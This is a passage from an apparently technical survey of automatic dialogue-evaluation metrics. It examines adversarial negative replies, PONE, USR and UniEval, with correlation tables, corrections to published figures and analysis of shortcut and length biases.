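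Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, tested both abilities. They trained the same BERT-based scorer on different sets of wrong replies and compared its scores with 1,500 human ratings. Two of their methods generate wrong replies automatically. Mask-and-fill blanks out parts of a relevant reply and fills them to suit an unrelated conversation, producing lines such as "I enjoyed a lot at the marriage" in answer to a question about a hotel. The keyword method generates a reply to an unrelated conversation using words from the real context or words related to them.

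| Wrong replies in training | Accuracy, adversarial test | Accuracy, random test | Spearman correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.31 |
| True replies altered by rules | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.39 |
| Similar replies found by search | 84.4% | 87.7% | 0.35 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.36 |
| Keyword method | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.40 |
| Written by people | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.37 |

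Human-written adversarial replies raised accuracy on the adversarial test by 13 percentage points but the correlation by only 0.06. Replies generated by simple rules, such as swapping names or adding a negation, did not improve accuracy but raised the correlation slightly more. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real systems more often make the contradictions and factual errors that such rules imitate. People also find it hard to invent the errors that machines make, such as replying from the wrong speaker's point of view.

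Training a scorer on harder wrong replies does not teach it to recognise unusual good ones. A person asked "Will you join us for the concert?" might answer, "It is supposed to rain this week." All the scorers that Gupta and colleagues used for comparison tended to give indirect answers like this low scores. Large language models can have the same difficulty. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 rejected 97% of the adversarial replies in DailyDialog++ but accepted only 80% of the valid ones.

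PONE, a metric by Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *PONE*, changes both sides of the training data. It starts from BERT-RUBER and chooses wrong replies that resemble the true one. From a random set of candidates nᵢ, it picks each with the probability

p(nᵢ) = exp(cos(g, nᵢ)/t) / Σⱼ exp(cos(g, nⱼ)/t)

where the cosines compare BERT embeddings and t controls how strongly the choice favours similar replies. With t = 0.1, a candidate with a cosine of 0.9 is about 20 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.6. If the true reply is "My wife is coming to get me", PONE might pick "Yes. She is meeting a client" instead of "Are you serious?" The more similar a candidate is, however, the more likely it is to be a good reply with the wrong label.

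PONE also adds valid replies, which a neural dialogue system generates for each message. Since some of these are poor, the scorer relabels them and trains again until the labels stop changing. Lan and colleagues tested the parts separately on 100 replies from each system, with these Spearman correlations:

| System and dataset | BERT-RUBER | Harder wrong replies only | Extra valid replies only | Full PONE |
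|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyNet, DailyDialog | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| CopyNet, Xiaohuangji | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Seq2Seq, Tencent | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Seq2Seq, DailyDialog | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

In all four tests, the extra valid replies helped at least as much as the harder wrong ones. This fits the one-to-many property, since one true reply per message gives a scorer little evidence of how much good replies can differ. With only 100 replies per test, the individual differences are uncertain. The gains were also smaller for two systems that use several earlier turns, where full PONE reached 0.34 and 0.32 against BERT-RUBER's 0.30 and 0.26.

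## Scoring without a reference reply: USR

RUBER's unreferenced half often did as well alone as with a reference. USR ("unsupervised and reference-free"), which Mehri and Eskenazi introduced in 2020, uses no reference. It gives an overall score and separate scores meant to measure qualities such as naturalness and the use of a given fact.

USR has three parts, all based on the pretrained language model RoBERTa:

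- The masked-word score measures how well the model can predict the words of the reply.
- The context score is the probability that the reply is the true one, given the conversation and the fact.
- The fact score is the same probability, given only the fact.

A regression formula then joins the parts into one number.

### Predicting the words of the reply

Mehri and Eskenazi first train RoBERTa further on conversations from Topical-Chat or PersonaChat, going through the data once. To score a reply, the program joins it to the context, hides one word of the reply at a time, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden word. It then adds up the logarithms:

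masked-word score = Σ ln p(wᵢ | context, other words of the reply)

The paper prints a minus sign before the sum, which, taken literally, would give the highest scores to the least predictable replies. The sign is probably a mistake. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues rebuilt USR for *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), and their masked-word score is higher for text copied from the context, which is easy to predict, than for human replies. They also report that the original model correlates with their human ratings as well as their rebuilt version does, so the original presumably also gives predictable replies higher scores.

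A sum of logarithms favours short replies, because every additional word lowers it. Suppose the model gives each word of a five-word reply a probability of 0.5, and each word of a fifteen-word reply a probability of 0.7. The sums are −3.47 and −5.35, so the shorter reply scores higher even though the model gives each of its words a lower probability. Dividing each sum by the number of words gives −0.69 and −0.36, which reverses the order. With the printed minus sign, the sum would favour long replies instead.

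The same problem affects multiple-choice tests in which a language model chooses the most probable answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that the model may often choose the shortest option, and lists two kinds of correction. One divides the answer's summed log-probability by its length, and the other subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. In dialogue, the subtraction would measure how much the context raises the probability of a reply, so a stock phrase that is likely in any context would score low.

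*Investigating the Impact of Pre-trained Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (2021) uses a masked-word score that divides by length but counts the words of both the context and the reply. On the rated Topical-Chat data, Yeh and colleagues count an average of 236 words in the context and 22 in the reply, so the reply would supply less than a tenth of the words in such a score.

Because the program hides only one word at a time, repetition also makes a reply easier for the model to predict, although a person would find it odd. The instructions for Mehri and Eskenazi's raters include the reply "i love tom brady . i love tom brady ." When the program hides "brady" in one sentence, the model can still read it in the other.

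The model also learns to predict the conversations without the facts, so it may assign a low probability to a reply just because the reply includes an unusual name or number from the given fact.

### Telling the true reply from a random one

For the context and fact scores, Mehri and Eskenazi train the same model further as a classifier. It receives a reply r and an input x and, like RUBER's unreferenced half, learns to output the probability that r is the true reply and not a random one. The input x contains the conversation and the fact for the context score, but only the fact for the fact score.

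In the USR paper, the conversation part of x is the dialogue history, but Deriu and colleagues report that the original implementation reads only the previous turn. On their data, the original implementation's context score had a Spearman correlation of 0.49 with human ratings. The classifier they rebuilt reached 0.40 with one turn and between 0.52 and 0.61 with more turns.

Mehri and Eskenazi expect the classifier to detect dull replies as well as irrelevant ones. A generic reply such as "thats true . i agree ." suits many conversations, so it appears in training both as a true reply and as a random one. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so its output should move towards 0.5.

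The argument follows from the way such a classifier works. If the training data contain equal numbers of true and random replies, the ideal output is

P(true | x, r) = p(r | x) / (p(r | x) + p(r))

where p(r | x) is how often people give the reply r after x, and p(r) is how often r comes up in a random draw. Suppose two people are discussing Patrick Stewart's drama classes. With invented frequencies, three possible replies would get these scores:

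| Reply | Frequency after x | Frequency in random draws | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor Jon Hamm taught drama too | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| That's true, I agree | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| The Soviet Union sent a spacecraft to Venus | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

Generic replies should therefore score above irrelevant replies and below specific ones. The value of 0.5 depends on having equal numbers of true and random replies. With nine random replies for every true one, the generic reply would get 0.1, but the order would stay the same.

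The formula gives high scores to replies that are closely connected to the input, which is not quite the same as being interesting. "Patrick Stewart is an actor" is specific to this conversation but still dull. A generic reply can also score well above 0.5 in contexts where it is especially common. If people say "I agree" three times as often after an opinion as elsewhere, the ideal output after an opinion is 0.75. Mehri and Eskenazi did not test generic replies separately, so the support for their argument comes from correlations with ratings of interest, which are 0.49 on Topical-Chat and 0.26 on PersonaChat.

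The classifier also has the weakness that comes from training on random replies. *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) later tested USR with adversarial wrong replies and found that its scores correlated only weakly with human ratings.

### The rated replies

To test USR, Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 contexts from each of the two collections. For Topical-Chat, they trained one neural network and used it to generate four replies per context. They generated one by always choosing the most probable next word, and the other three by drawing each word at random from a larger or smaller set of probable ones. For PersonaChat, they used one reply per context from each of three existing systems. They also included two human replies for each context, the original and one written for the study, which brought the totals to 360 replies for Topical-Chat and 300 for PersonaChat.

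Three raters scored every reply on six questions:

| Quality | Scale | Rater agreement, Topical-Chat | Rater agreement, PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0–1 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Natural | 1–3 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Maintains context | 1–3 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Interesting | 1–3 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Uses knowledge | 0–1 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall quality | 1–5 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Agreement here is the average Spearman correlation between pairs of raters. It is higher for overall quality than for most of the separate qualities, even though the instructions gave raters more freedom in scoring overall quality.

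The new human replies averaged 4.80 for overall quality on both Topical-Chat and PersonaChat, while the original replies averaged 4.25 and 4.36. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that the people who wrote the new replies had the rating in mind, while the original speakers cared more about the conversation as a whole. Average scores for machine replies ranged from 2.29 to 2.76 on Topical-Chat and from 2.98 to 3.47 on PersonaChat.

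The researchers excluded the original replies when they compared metrics, because reference-based metrics use those replies as references. This left 300 replies for Topical-Chat and 240 for PersonaChat.

### Joining the parts, and the word "unsupervised"

The regression began as an analysis of the raters. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a formula that predicts a reply's overall rating from its other five ratings:

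overall = b + w₁ × understandable + w₂ × natural + w₃ × context + w₄ × interesting + w₅ × knowledge

The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the actual overall ratings. The researchers take this as a sign that the five qualities cover everything important. But the questionnaire asked for an overall impression "given your answers above", which encouraged raters to base it on those five answers.

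USR uses the same formula with automatic scores in place of the five ratings. Because it has only three parts, some of them fill more than one place. For each quality, the researchers used the part that worked best on the collection in question:

| Quality | Input for Topical-Chat | Input for PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Masked-word score | Masked-word score |
| Natural | Masked-word score | Context score |
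| Maintains context | Context score | Context score |
| Interesting | Context score | Context score |
| Uses knowledge | Fact score | Context score |

The label "unsupervised" is accurate only for USR's three parts, which learn from unrated conversations. Human ratings determined the formula's weights and guided the choice of inputs, and those ratings came from the same study that tested the metric.

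USR's formula involves little supervision. It has six adjustable numbers, compared with 5,000 in ADEM, which leaves little room for overfitting to particular replies. The regression was also fitted without the automatic scores, so its weights could not be adjusted to make those scores fit the overall ratings. Still, anyone who applies USR to a new kind of conversation has to either assume that the old weights and inputs suit it or collect new ratings.

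The five people who rated Topical-Chat replies also differed in how they weighted the qualities. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a separate formula for each person and found that one rater gave particular weight to naturalness and another to the use of the fact. They suggest that developers could change the weights to suit an application or even an individual user, but they did not try this.

Leaving the automatic scores out of the fitting also has a drawback. The weights reflect how much each quality matters when a person judges it, but not how badly an automatic score may measure it. Suppose context and understandability deserve equal weight, the context score correlates with overall quality at 0.48, and the understandability score is pure noise. If both scores have the same spread, their average correlates at 0.48/√2, or about 0.34. A regression on the automatic scores would give the noisy one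 almost no weight, but it would make the metric more dependent on ratings.

### How well USR matches overall ratings

The paper gives the turn-level correlations with overall quality twice, with the columns labelled differently. The main tables list Spearman correlations of 0.42 for USR and 0.34 for METEOR on Topical-Chat, and 0.47 and 0.25 on PersonaChat. The appendix lists the same numbers as Pearson correlations.

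The appendix is almost certainly right. When Yeh and colleagues recalculated the correlations on the same ratings, METEOR had a Pearson correlation of 0.34 and a Spearman correlation of 0.39 on Topical-Chat, and their figures for BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L follow the appendix as well. The error affects every metric in the main tables for overall quality, so the usual Spearman figures for F-1, BLEU and BERTScore on these data are also Pearson correlations. With the headings corrected, the results are:

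| Metric | Topical-Chat, Spearman | Topical-Chat, Pearson | PersonaChat, Spearman | PersonaChat, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore, base model | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Masked-word score | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Context score | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Fact score | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

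On Topical-Chat, USR's lead over METEOR in Spearman correlation shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03, which is too small a difference to confirm with 300 replies. On PersonaChat, the lead is still clear at 0.14.

The correction matters most for the context score on PersonaChat. In the main table, the context score beats the complete metric by only 0.48 to 0.47, but in Spearman correlation it leads by 0.61 to 0.41. A developer working with such conversations would therefore do better to use the context score alone. The abstract gives USR's turn-level correlation on PersonaChat as 0.48, which appears to be the context score's figure, not USR's.

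Mehri and Eskenazi say the context score does well because bad replies in PersonaChat usually ignore either the conversation or the speaker's profile. This doesn't explain why adding the masked-word score lowers the Spearman correlation so much and the Pearson correlation so little. A likely reason is that a confident classifier puts most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Spearman correlation uses only rank, so it counts even the difference between 0.9990 and 0.9999. Once the formula adds the masked-word score, differences in that score outweigh such small gaps and determine the order.

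Deriu and colleagues found a smaller loss with their rebuilt version. They collected ratings of 600 to 800 replies from each of three collections, and the Spearman correlations were:

| Collection | Masked-word score | Context score | Complete USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| PersonaChat | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The complete metric helped only on Empathetic Dialogues, where the masked-word score was a fairly good guide. On the other two datasets, only the classifier was useful.

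The mix of replies also makes the Topical-Chat result look better than it is. One in five of the tested replies is human-written, and these average 4.80, compared with 2.46 for the machine replies. A program that gave 1 to every human reply and 0 to every machine reply would have a Pearson correlation with the ratings of at least 0.47, which is higher than USR's 0.42. The covariance between its scores and the ratings would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.34, or 0.374. The standard deviation of its scores would be 0.4, and that of ratings between 1 and 5 can be at most 2.0, so the correlation would be at least 0.374/(0.4 × 2.0).

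Such a program would be useless for choosing between two versions of a chatbot, since it gives all their replies the same score. Mehri and Eskenazi do not report correlations for the machine replies alone, so we can't tell how much of USR's 0.42 correlation comes from ranking those replies.

### Whether the parts measure separate qualities

USR's designers call its parts interpretable, meaning that each one tells a developer about a particular quality. If so, each part should correlate well with the quality it stands for and less well with the others. The appendix gives the Spearman correlations for every combination:

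| Human rating | Masked-word score | Context score | Fact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topical-Chat* | | | |
| Understandable | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Natural | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Maintains context | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Interesting | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Uses knowledge | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| *PersonaChat* | | | |
| Understandable | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Natural | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
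| Maintains context | 0.21 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Interesting | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Uses knowledge | −0.08 | 0.63 | −0.09 |

The masked-word score is meant to measure whether a reply is understandable and natural. On Topical-Chat, it correlates just as well with interest and with maintaining the context. On PersonaChat, it correlates best with maintaining the context, and the context score correlates better with naturalness than the masked-word score does.

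On Topical-Chat, the fact score correlates best with the quality it is meant to measure, use of the fact. On PersonaChat it does not correlate with that quality, even though raters agreed more about use of the fact than about any other quality. The context score, whose input also includes the fact, reaches a correlation of 0.63 with it there. Mehri and Eskenazi do not explain why the fact score fails on PersonaChat.

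Some of the overlap comes from the ratings. Under the instructions, a reply earns the top mark for interest if it is very interesting or presents an interesting fact, so a Topical-Chat reply that uses its fact well will usually score highly on both interest and use of the fact. The instructions also give the same reply, "yeah it was back in 1975", as an example of both a hard-to-understand reply and an unnatural one. The new human replies were also rated above the machine replies on every quality, so any metric that scores human writing higher will correlate with all of them.

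Length and predictability could produce some of these correlations as well. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) compared reference-free metrics with two simple measures, the number of words in the reply and its perplexity, computed without the context. Perplexity measures how hard the words are for a language model to predict. On the Topical-Chat ratings, a combination of the two measures did significantly better than any learned metric they tested.

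That test did not include USR, but it did include USL-H, which also combines three trained models. On Topical-Chat, USL-H's scores correlated more strongly with reply length (0.36) than with human ratings (0.32). USR's masked-word score may have the same problem, because a sum of log-probabilities depends directly on both the length and the predictability of the reply. If the score rises from one version of a chatbot to the next, the replies may have become more natural, or only shorter and more conventional.

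The complete metric is no easier to interpret. On PersonaChat, USR's Spearman correlation with ratings of how interesting replies are is 0.02, even though the context score supplies four of its five inputs and has a correlation of 0.26. The masked-word score, whose correlation with these ratings is slightly negative, probably determines how USR ranks many replies. USR would therefore give almost no guidance to a developer trying to make a PersonaChat system more interesting.

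### What its designers recommend it for

Mehri and Eskenazi intend USR to help researchers choose between models and settings during development. They say researchers should use it alongside human evaluation, and not to claim that one method is better than another. The system-level correlation of 1.0 is little reason to relax that rule, since it comes from only five sources of replies on Topical-Chat and four on PersonaChat.

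Mehri and Eskenazi also warn that USR may not work for systems that select existing replies instead of composing new ones, especially if a system resembles USR's own classifier. Such a system chooses the reply that its classifier rates most likely to be the true one. USR's classifier would then tend to give that reply a high score even when it is wrong, because the two classifiers would share many mistakes. Mehri and Eskenazi did not measure the size of this effect.

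## One model asked several yes-or-no questions: UniEval

USR scores different qualities with different parts, and the parts do not reliably measure what they are meant to. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces UniEval, a metric that uses a single model instead. UniEval gives the model a reply and a yes-or-no question about one quality, such as naturalness, and turns the answer into a score. One version scores summaries, and another scores dialogue without using a reference reply.

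### From an answer to a score

UniEval uses T5, a pretrained language model that reads one text and generates another. For dialogue, UniEval keeps the qualities that Mehri and Eskenazi's raters judged but renames most of them. Each quality has its own question and input.

| Dimension | Question | Text that T5 reads |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Is this a natural response in the dialogue? | Reply |
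| Coherence | Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history? | Reply and context |
| Engagingness | Is this an engaging and informative response according to the dialogue history and fact? | Reply, context and fact |
| Groundedness | Does this response use knowledge from the fact? | Reply and fact |

UniEval does not use T5's answer itself, only the probabilities of the two possible answers:

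score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose T5 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "No" 0.20, and all other words together 0.20. UniEval divides the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Dividing by this sum removes the effect of the other words.

Zhong (2022) gives an example in the instructions for UniEval's code. One speaker claims to know a lot about websites and asks if the other does too. The other replies "i do too", then asks a question that includes the fact supplied for the reply, that the three-line menu button is called a hamburger button. UniEval gives the reply 0.950 for naturalness, 0.973 for coherence, 0.9996 for groundedness and 1.750 for engagingness. Engagingness can exceed 1 because UniEval scores each sentence separately on this dimension and adds up the scores.

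### General practice with yes-or-no questions

Zhong and colleagues considered a large set of human ratings too expensive, so they trained T5 on other data in two stages. The first stage used 185,523 yes-or-no questions unrelated to rating replies.

| Kind of question | Examples | What T5 has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inference and paraphrase | 85,801 | Whether one text follows from another or means the same |
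| Opening sentences | 60,000 | Whether a sentence is the first one of a given news article |
| Grammar | 9,594 | Whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| General questions | 30,128 | For instance, whether two names refer to the same kind of sugar |

One inference example states that two shooting victims were teenagers, but the accompanying news report gives their ages as 28 and 39, so the right answer is "No". Such examples could help with groundedness. The opening sentences are meant to teach the model how sentences fit together, and the varied general questions should make its answers depend on what each question asks.

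### Pseudo data and possible shortcuts

In the second stage, T5 learned the four dialogue dimensions from pseudo data, which Zhong and colleagues made from Topical-Chat using rules. Each dimension had 30,000 examples, half labeled "Yes" and half "No". For naturalness, coherence and engagingness, the "Yes" examples were people's original replies.

A model trained this way may learn a shortcut, a cue that separates the two halves of the training data but is not the quality being judged. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, provide evidence on two of the four dimensions. They used Mehri and Eskenazi's Topical-Chat replies and 900 DailyDialog replies that Zhao and colleagues collected ratings for. They also altered or replaced the true replies in up to 20 ways and counted how often UniEval's overall score was higher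 for the altered version.

For **naturalness**, the program repeats, deletes or shuffles a run of about three words in a real reply. In one damaged reply, a repeated phrase about Han Solo interrupts a sentence about a film's acting. T5 could learn to detect these faults without learning what makes a fluent sentence sound stiff or odd.

Vasselli and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they jumbled, repeated or dropped words, UniEval scored the damaged reply higher than the original only 3% of the time on DailyDialog and almost never on Topical-Chat. But on the rated DailyDialog replies, its naturalness score had a Kendall correlation of only 0.117 with human ratings of grammar. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, 0.117 means that UniEval put about 56% of the pairs in the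 same order as the human ratings, while guessing would give 50%. Llama 2, a language model that the researchers prompted for scores, reached 0.488, so the ratings varied enough to be predictable.

The labels are also noisy. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that deleting an unimportant run of words may leave a sentence fluent, even though it is labeled as bad in the training data.

For coherence, the wrong replies are real replies from other conversations, so a model can reject most of them by topic alone, just as the scorers that Sai and colleagues tested could.

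A reply that copies the previous line is on topic but adds nothing. Vasselli and colleagues used the previous line as the whole reply or put it in front of the true reply, and on DailyDialog UniEval scored these versions higher than the true reply 76% of the time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness on four dialogue datasets in *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*. Replies that merely negated the previous line fooled UniEval in 74 to 84 of 100 cases, compared with 4 to 22 for jumbled replies.

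On Topical-Chat, repetition succeeded only 4% of the time, even though the researchers also tried using the given fact as the reply. They suggest that repetition is easier to detect when replies are longer, as true replies average 23 tokens on Topical-Chat and 8 on DailyDialog. It may also matter that the overall score for Topical-Chat includes groundedness, and a copied line rarely uses the new fact, or that UniEval was trained on Topical-Chat. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

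**Engagingness.** DialoGPT, a neural dialogue system, generates the dull replies from only one sentence of the conversation, so it tends to produce lines such as "i'm so glad i'm not the only one who thinks this". All the good replies are human, so T5 could learn to tell human writing from DialoGPT's. It could also learn to check whether the reply mentions the fact, which DialoGPT has not seen. Either cue would help on Topical-Chat, where raters preferred the new human replies on every quality, but human-like style would help little in comparing two fluent chatbots. This is conjecture, since neither Zhong and colleagues nor Vasselli and colleagues tested for these shortcuts directly.

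For groundedness, the "Yes" examples are paraphrased sentences from the conversation's own facts, and the "No" examples are sentences from other conversations' facts. T5 could separate them using shared names and unusual words. For example, one fact places Batman's Gotham City in New Jersey. A reply that placed it in New York would share nearly all the same words, but the method for creating "No" examples never produces such a mistake. The inference questions from the first stage may reduce this problem, but Zhong and colleagues did not test replies that misstate a fact.

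### Learning one dimension after another

When Zhong and colleagues trained one model on a mix of examples from all four dimensions, it did worse on some dimensions than a model trained on that dimension alone, an effect known as negative transfer. This probably happens because the same reply can need a "Yes" for one dimension and a "No" for another. For example, a well-written remark about a spacecraft is natural, but it is incoherent in a conversation about drama classes. The model uses the same weights for both questions, so a training step that makes "Yes" less likely for coherence can also make it less likely for naturalness.

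UniEval therefore learns coherence first, then naturalness, groundedness and engagingness. Training on only the newest dimension could make the model worse at the earlier ones, so each stage also includes a random 20% of the earlier data. If this means 20% of each earlier set, the last stage combines 30,000 engagingness examples with 18,000 from the other three dimensions.

Zhong and colleagues say that the sequence lets a model learn simple features of language before dimensions that require more understanding. Their order does not quite follow this principle, because coherence comes before naturalness. They compared the sequence only with mixed training, so the benefit could come from the replay or from the different amounts of training for each dimension, rather than from the order.

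### Results on Topical-Chat

The table shows turn-level Spearman correlations with the human ratings of each dimension. "Separate models" means a different T5 for every dimension. The last row is an estimate of how well one more person would match the average of three raters, based on how much the raters agreed.

| Metric | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
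| BERTScore | 0.209 | 0.233 | 0.335 | 0.317 | 0.273 |
| METEOR | 0.191 | 0.302 | 0.439 | 0.391 | 0.331 |
| USR | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.403 |
| UniEval, separate models | 0.547 | 0.607 | 0.596 | 0.511 | 0.565 |
| UniEval, mixed training | 0.512 | 0.609 | 0.563 | 0.456 | 0.535 |
| UniEval, in sequence | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| In sequence, no general practice | 0.478 | 0.579 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.513 |
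| One more human rater (estimate) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

UniEval's average of 0.577 is 43% higher than USR's 0.403. Both metrics were trained on Topical-Chat conversations, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But they use different pretrained models, so UniEval's lead may not come only from its questions and pseudo data.

UniEval comes within 0.1 of the estimate for a human rater on coherence, engagingness and naturalness. The gap is much larger for groundedness, where people agree well on whether a reply uses the fact.

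The differences between versions of UniEval are less certain. With about 300 replies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.55 is roughly 0.47 to 0.62. Training in sequence is clearly no worse on average than using four separate models, and it produces only one model to store. Its advantage over mixed training is largest for groundedness and almost absent for naturalness and coherence.

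Groundedness also depends most on the general practice. Its correlation falls from 0.575 to 0.440 without it. The inference questions are the most plausible reason, but Zhong and colleagues removed the four kinds of question one at a time only for summaries, where each removal lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.479 to between 0.456 and 0.472. Even without any general practice, the dialogue version still correlates much better with human ratings than USR does.

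Readers may find much lower figures for UniEval in other papers. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) lists its average correlations on Topical-Chat as 0.552 for Pearson and 0.417 for Spearman. The 0.417 is probably a Kendall correlation, which is usually lower than Spearman on the same data. In Vasselli and colleagues' test, UniEval's Kendall correlations for the four dimensions average 0.44.

### Whether the answers depend on the question

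If UniEval measures separate qualities, a model trained on one dimension should match the ratings of that dimension best. Zhong and colleagues tested their separate models on all four, with these Spearman correlations:

| Model trained on | Naturalness ratings | Coherence ratings | Engagingness ratings | Groundedness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | **0.547** | 0.458 | 0.528 | 0.266 |
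| Coherence | 0.468 | **0.607** | 0.474 | 0.235 |
| Engagingness | 0.427 | 0.477 | **0.596** | 0.431 |
| Groundedness | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.318 | **0.511** |

Every model does best on its own dimension, which is a clear improvement on USR's parts. Correlations with the other dimensions are still high, except for groundedness. The naturalness model's scores have a correlation of 0.458 with coherence, compared with 0.377 for USR, even though its input is only the reply. Without the conversation, the model cannot measure whether the reply fits, so it must be using features of the reply that happen to go with coherence in these data, such as signs of human writing.

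Zhong and colleagues also tested UniEval on a question it had not been trained on: "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" UniEval's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with human ratings, compared with 0.327 for the best part of USR. The Pearson correlations were closer, at 0.380 and 0.326. They take this as evidence that users can add new dimensions by rewriting the question.

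Later results cast doubt on that conclusion. Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Oracle Has Spoken*, scored replies from several language models with UniEval and found a Pearson correlation of 0.989 between its naturalness and understandability scores. For both questions, UniEval receives only the reply, and the wording differs by little more than one adjective. UniEval probably gives nearly the same answer to both, and succeeds on understandability, the new question, because people's ratings of the two qualities are related. A new dimension unlike the four in training would be a harder test.

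### Other kinds of conversation

The original UniEval paper took both its training data and its only dialogue benchmark from Topical-Chat. Vasselli and colleagues confirmed that the test conversations were not among the training examples, so UniEval had not memorised them. But it was still trained on the same style of conversation, with similar topics and facts.

Zhong and colleagues also tested UniEval on sentences from restaurant and hotel information systems, the closest thing to a second dialogue test in the original paper. They used the version trained on summaries, without further training. Its average Spearman correlation with ratings of naturalness and informativeness was 0.282, compared with 0.172 for BERTScore. T5 with only the general training reached 0.255, so the training on summaries added little.

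DailyDialog is a better test for everyday conversation. It has no given facts, so Vasselli and colleagues had to adapt the metric, and the Kendall correlation with overall ratings rose at each step:

| Version of UniEval | Correlation on DailyDialog |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.198 |
| Groundedness removed | 0.219 |
| Understandability also removed | 0.236 |
| No mention of a fact in the engagingness question | 0.337 |
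| Less weight on grammar | 0.347 |

Rewriting one question helped more than all the other changes together, so UniEval may be much less accurate if a developer uses it unchanged on conversations without facts. The final figure is probably a little higher than it would be on new data, since the researchers developed and tested the changes on the same ratings.

On Topical-Chat, which it had learned from, UniEval's overall correlation was 0.487, higher than that of two prompted language models, Llama 2 (0.445) and Mixtral (0.440). On DailyDialog, UniEval scored below both Llama 2 (0.418) and Mixtral (0.514). Harder-to-judge replies alone don't explain UniEval's lower result on DailyDialog, because Llama 2 did only slightly worse there than on Topical-Chat and Mixtral did better. UniEval has about 800 million parameters, far fewer than either model, so it remains an economical choice for conversations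 that resemble Topical-Chat.

### Adding up engagingness

UniEval sums engagingness scores over the sentences of a reply. The idea comes from *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021), which measures how much information a reply conveys in total. The sum rewards length as well as engagingness, so a reply with two sentences that score 0.6 and 0.5 gets 1.1 and beats a single sentence that scores 0.95.

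Dull sentences can get high scores too. In the hamburger-button example, the two sentences together score 1.750 and neither can score more than 1, so "I do too" must contribute at least 0.75, although it contains no information about the topic.

By default, the overall score is the average of the four dimensions and understandability. In the same example it is 1.124, higher than four of the five scores. If replies differ greatly in length, engagingness can outweigh the other four scores.

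This happened when Chen, Babkin and colleagues used UniEval to study Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared five sizes of Pythia before and after further training on conversations. Before this training, the models tend to continue a prompt with repetitive text instead of answering it. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge several aspects of the replies, including whether they followed the conventions of taking turns. The averages on Dolly, a collection of prompts and answers, were:

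| Parameters | Engagingness, before | Engagingness, after | UniEval overall, before | UniEval overall, after | GPT-4 on turn-taking, before | GPT-4 on turn-taking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 410 million | 15.8 | 2.9 | 3.64 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 9.4 | 3.3 | 2.30 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.64 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
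| 6.9 billion | 14.5 | 3.0 | 3.40 | 1.17 | 1.7 | 7.1 |

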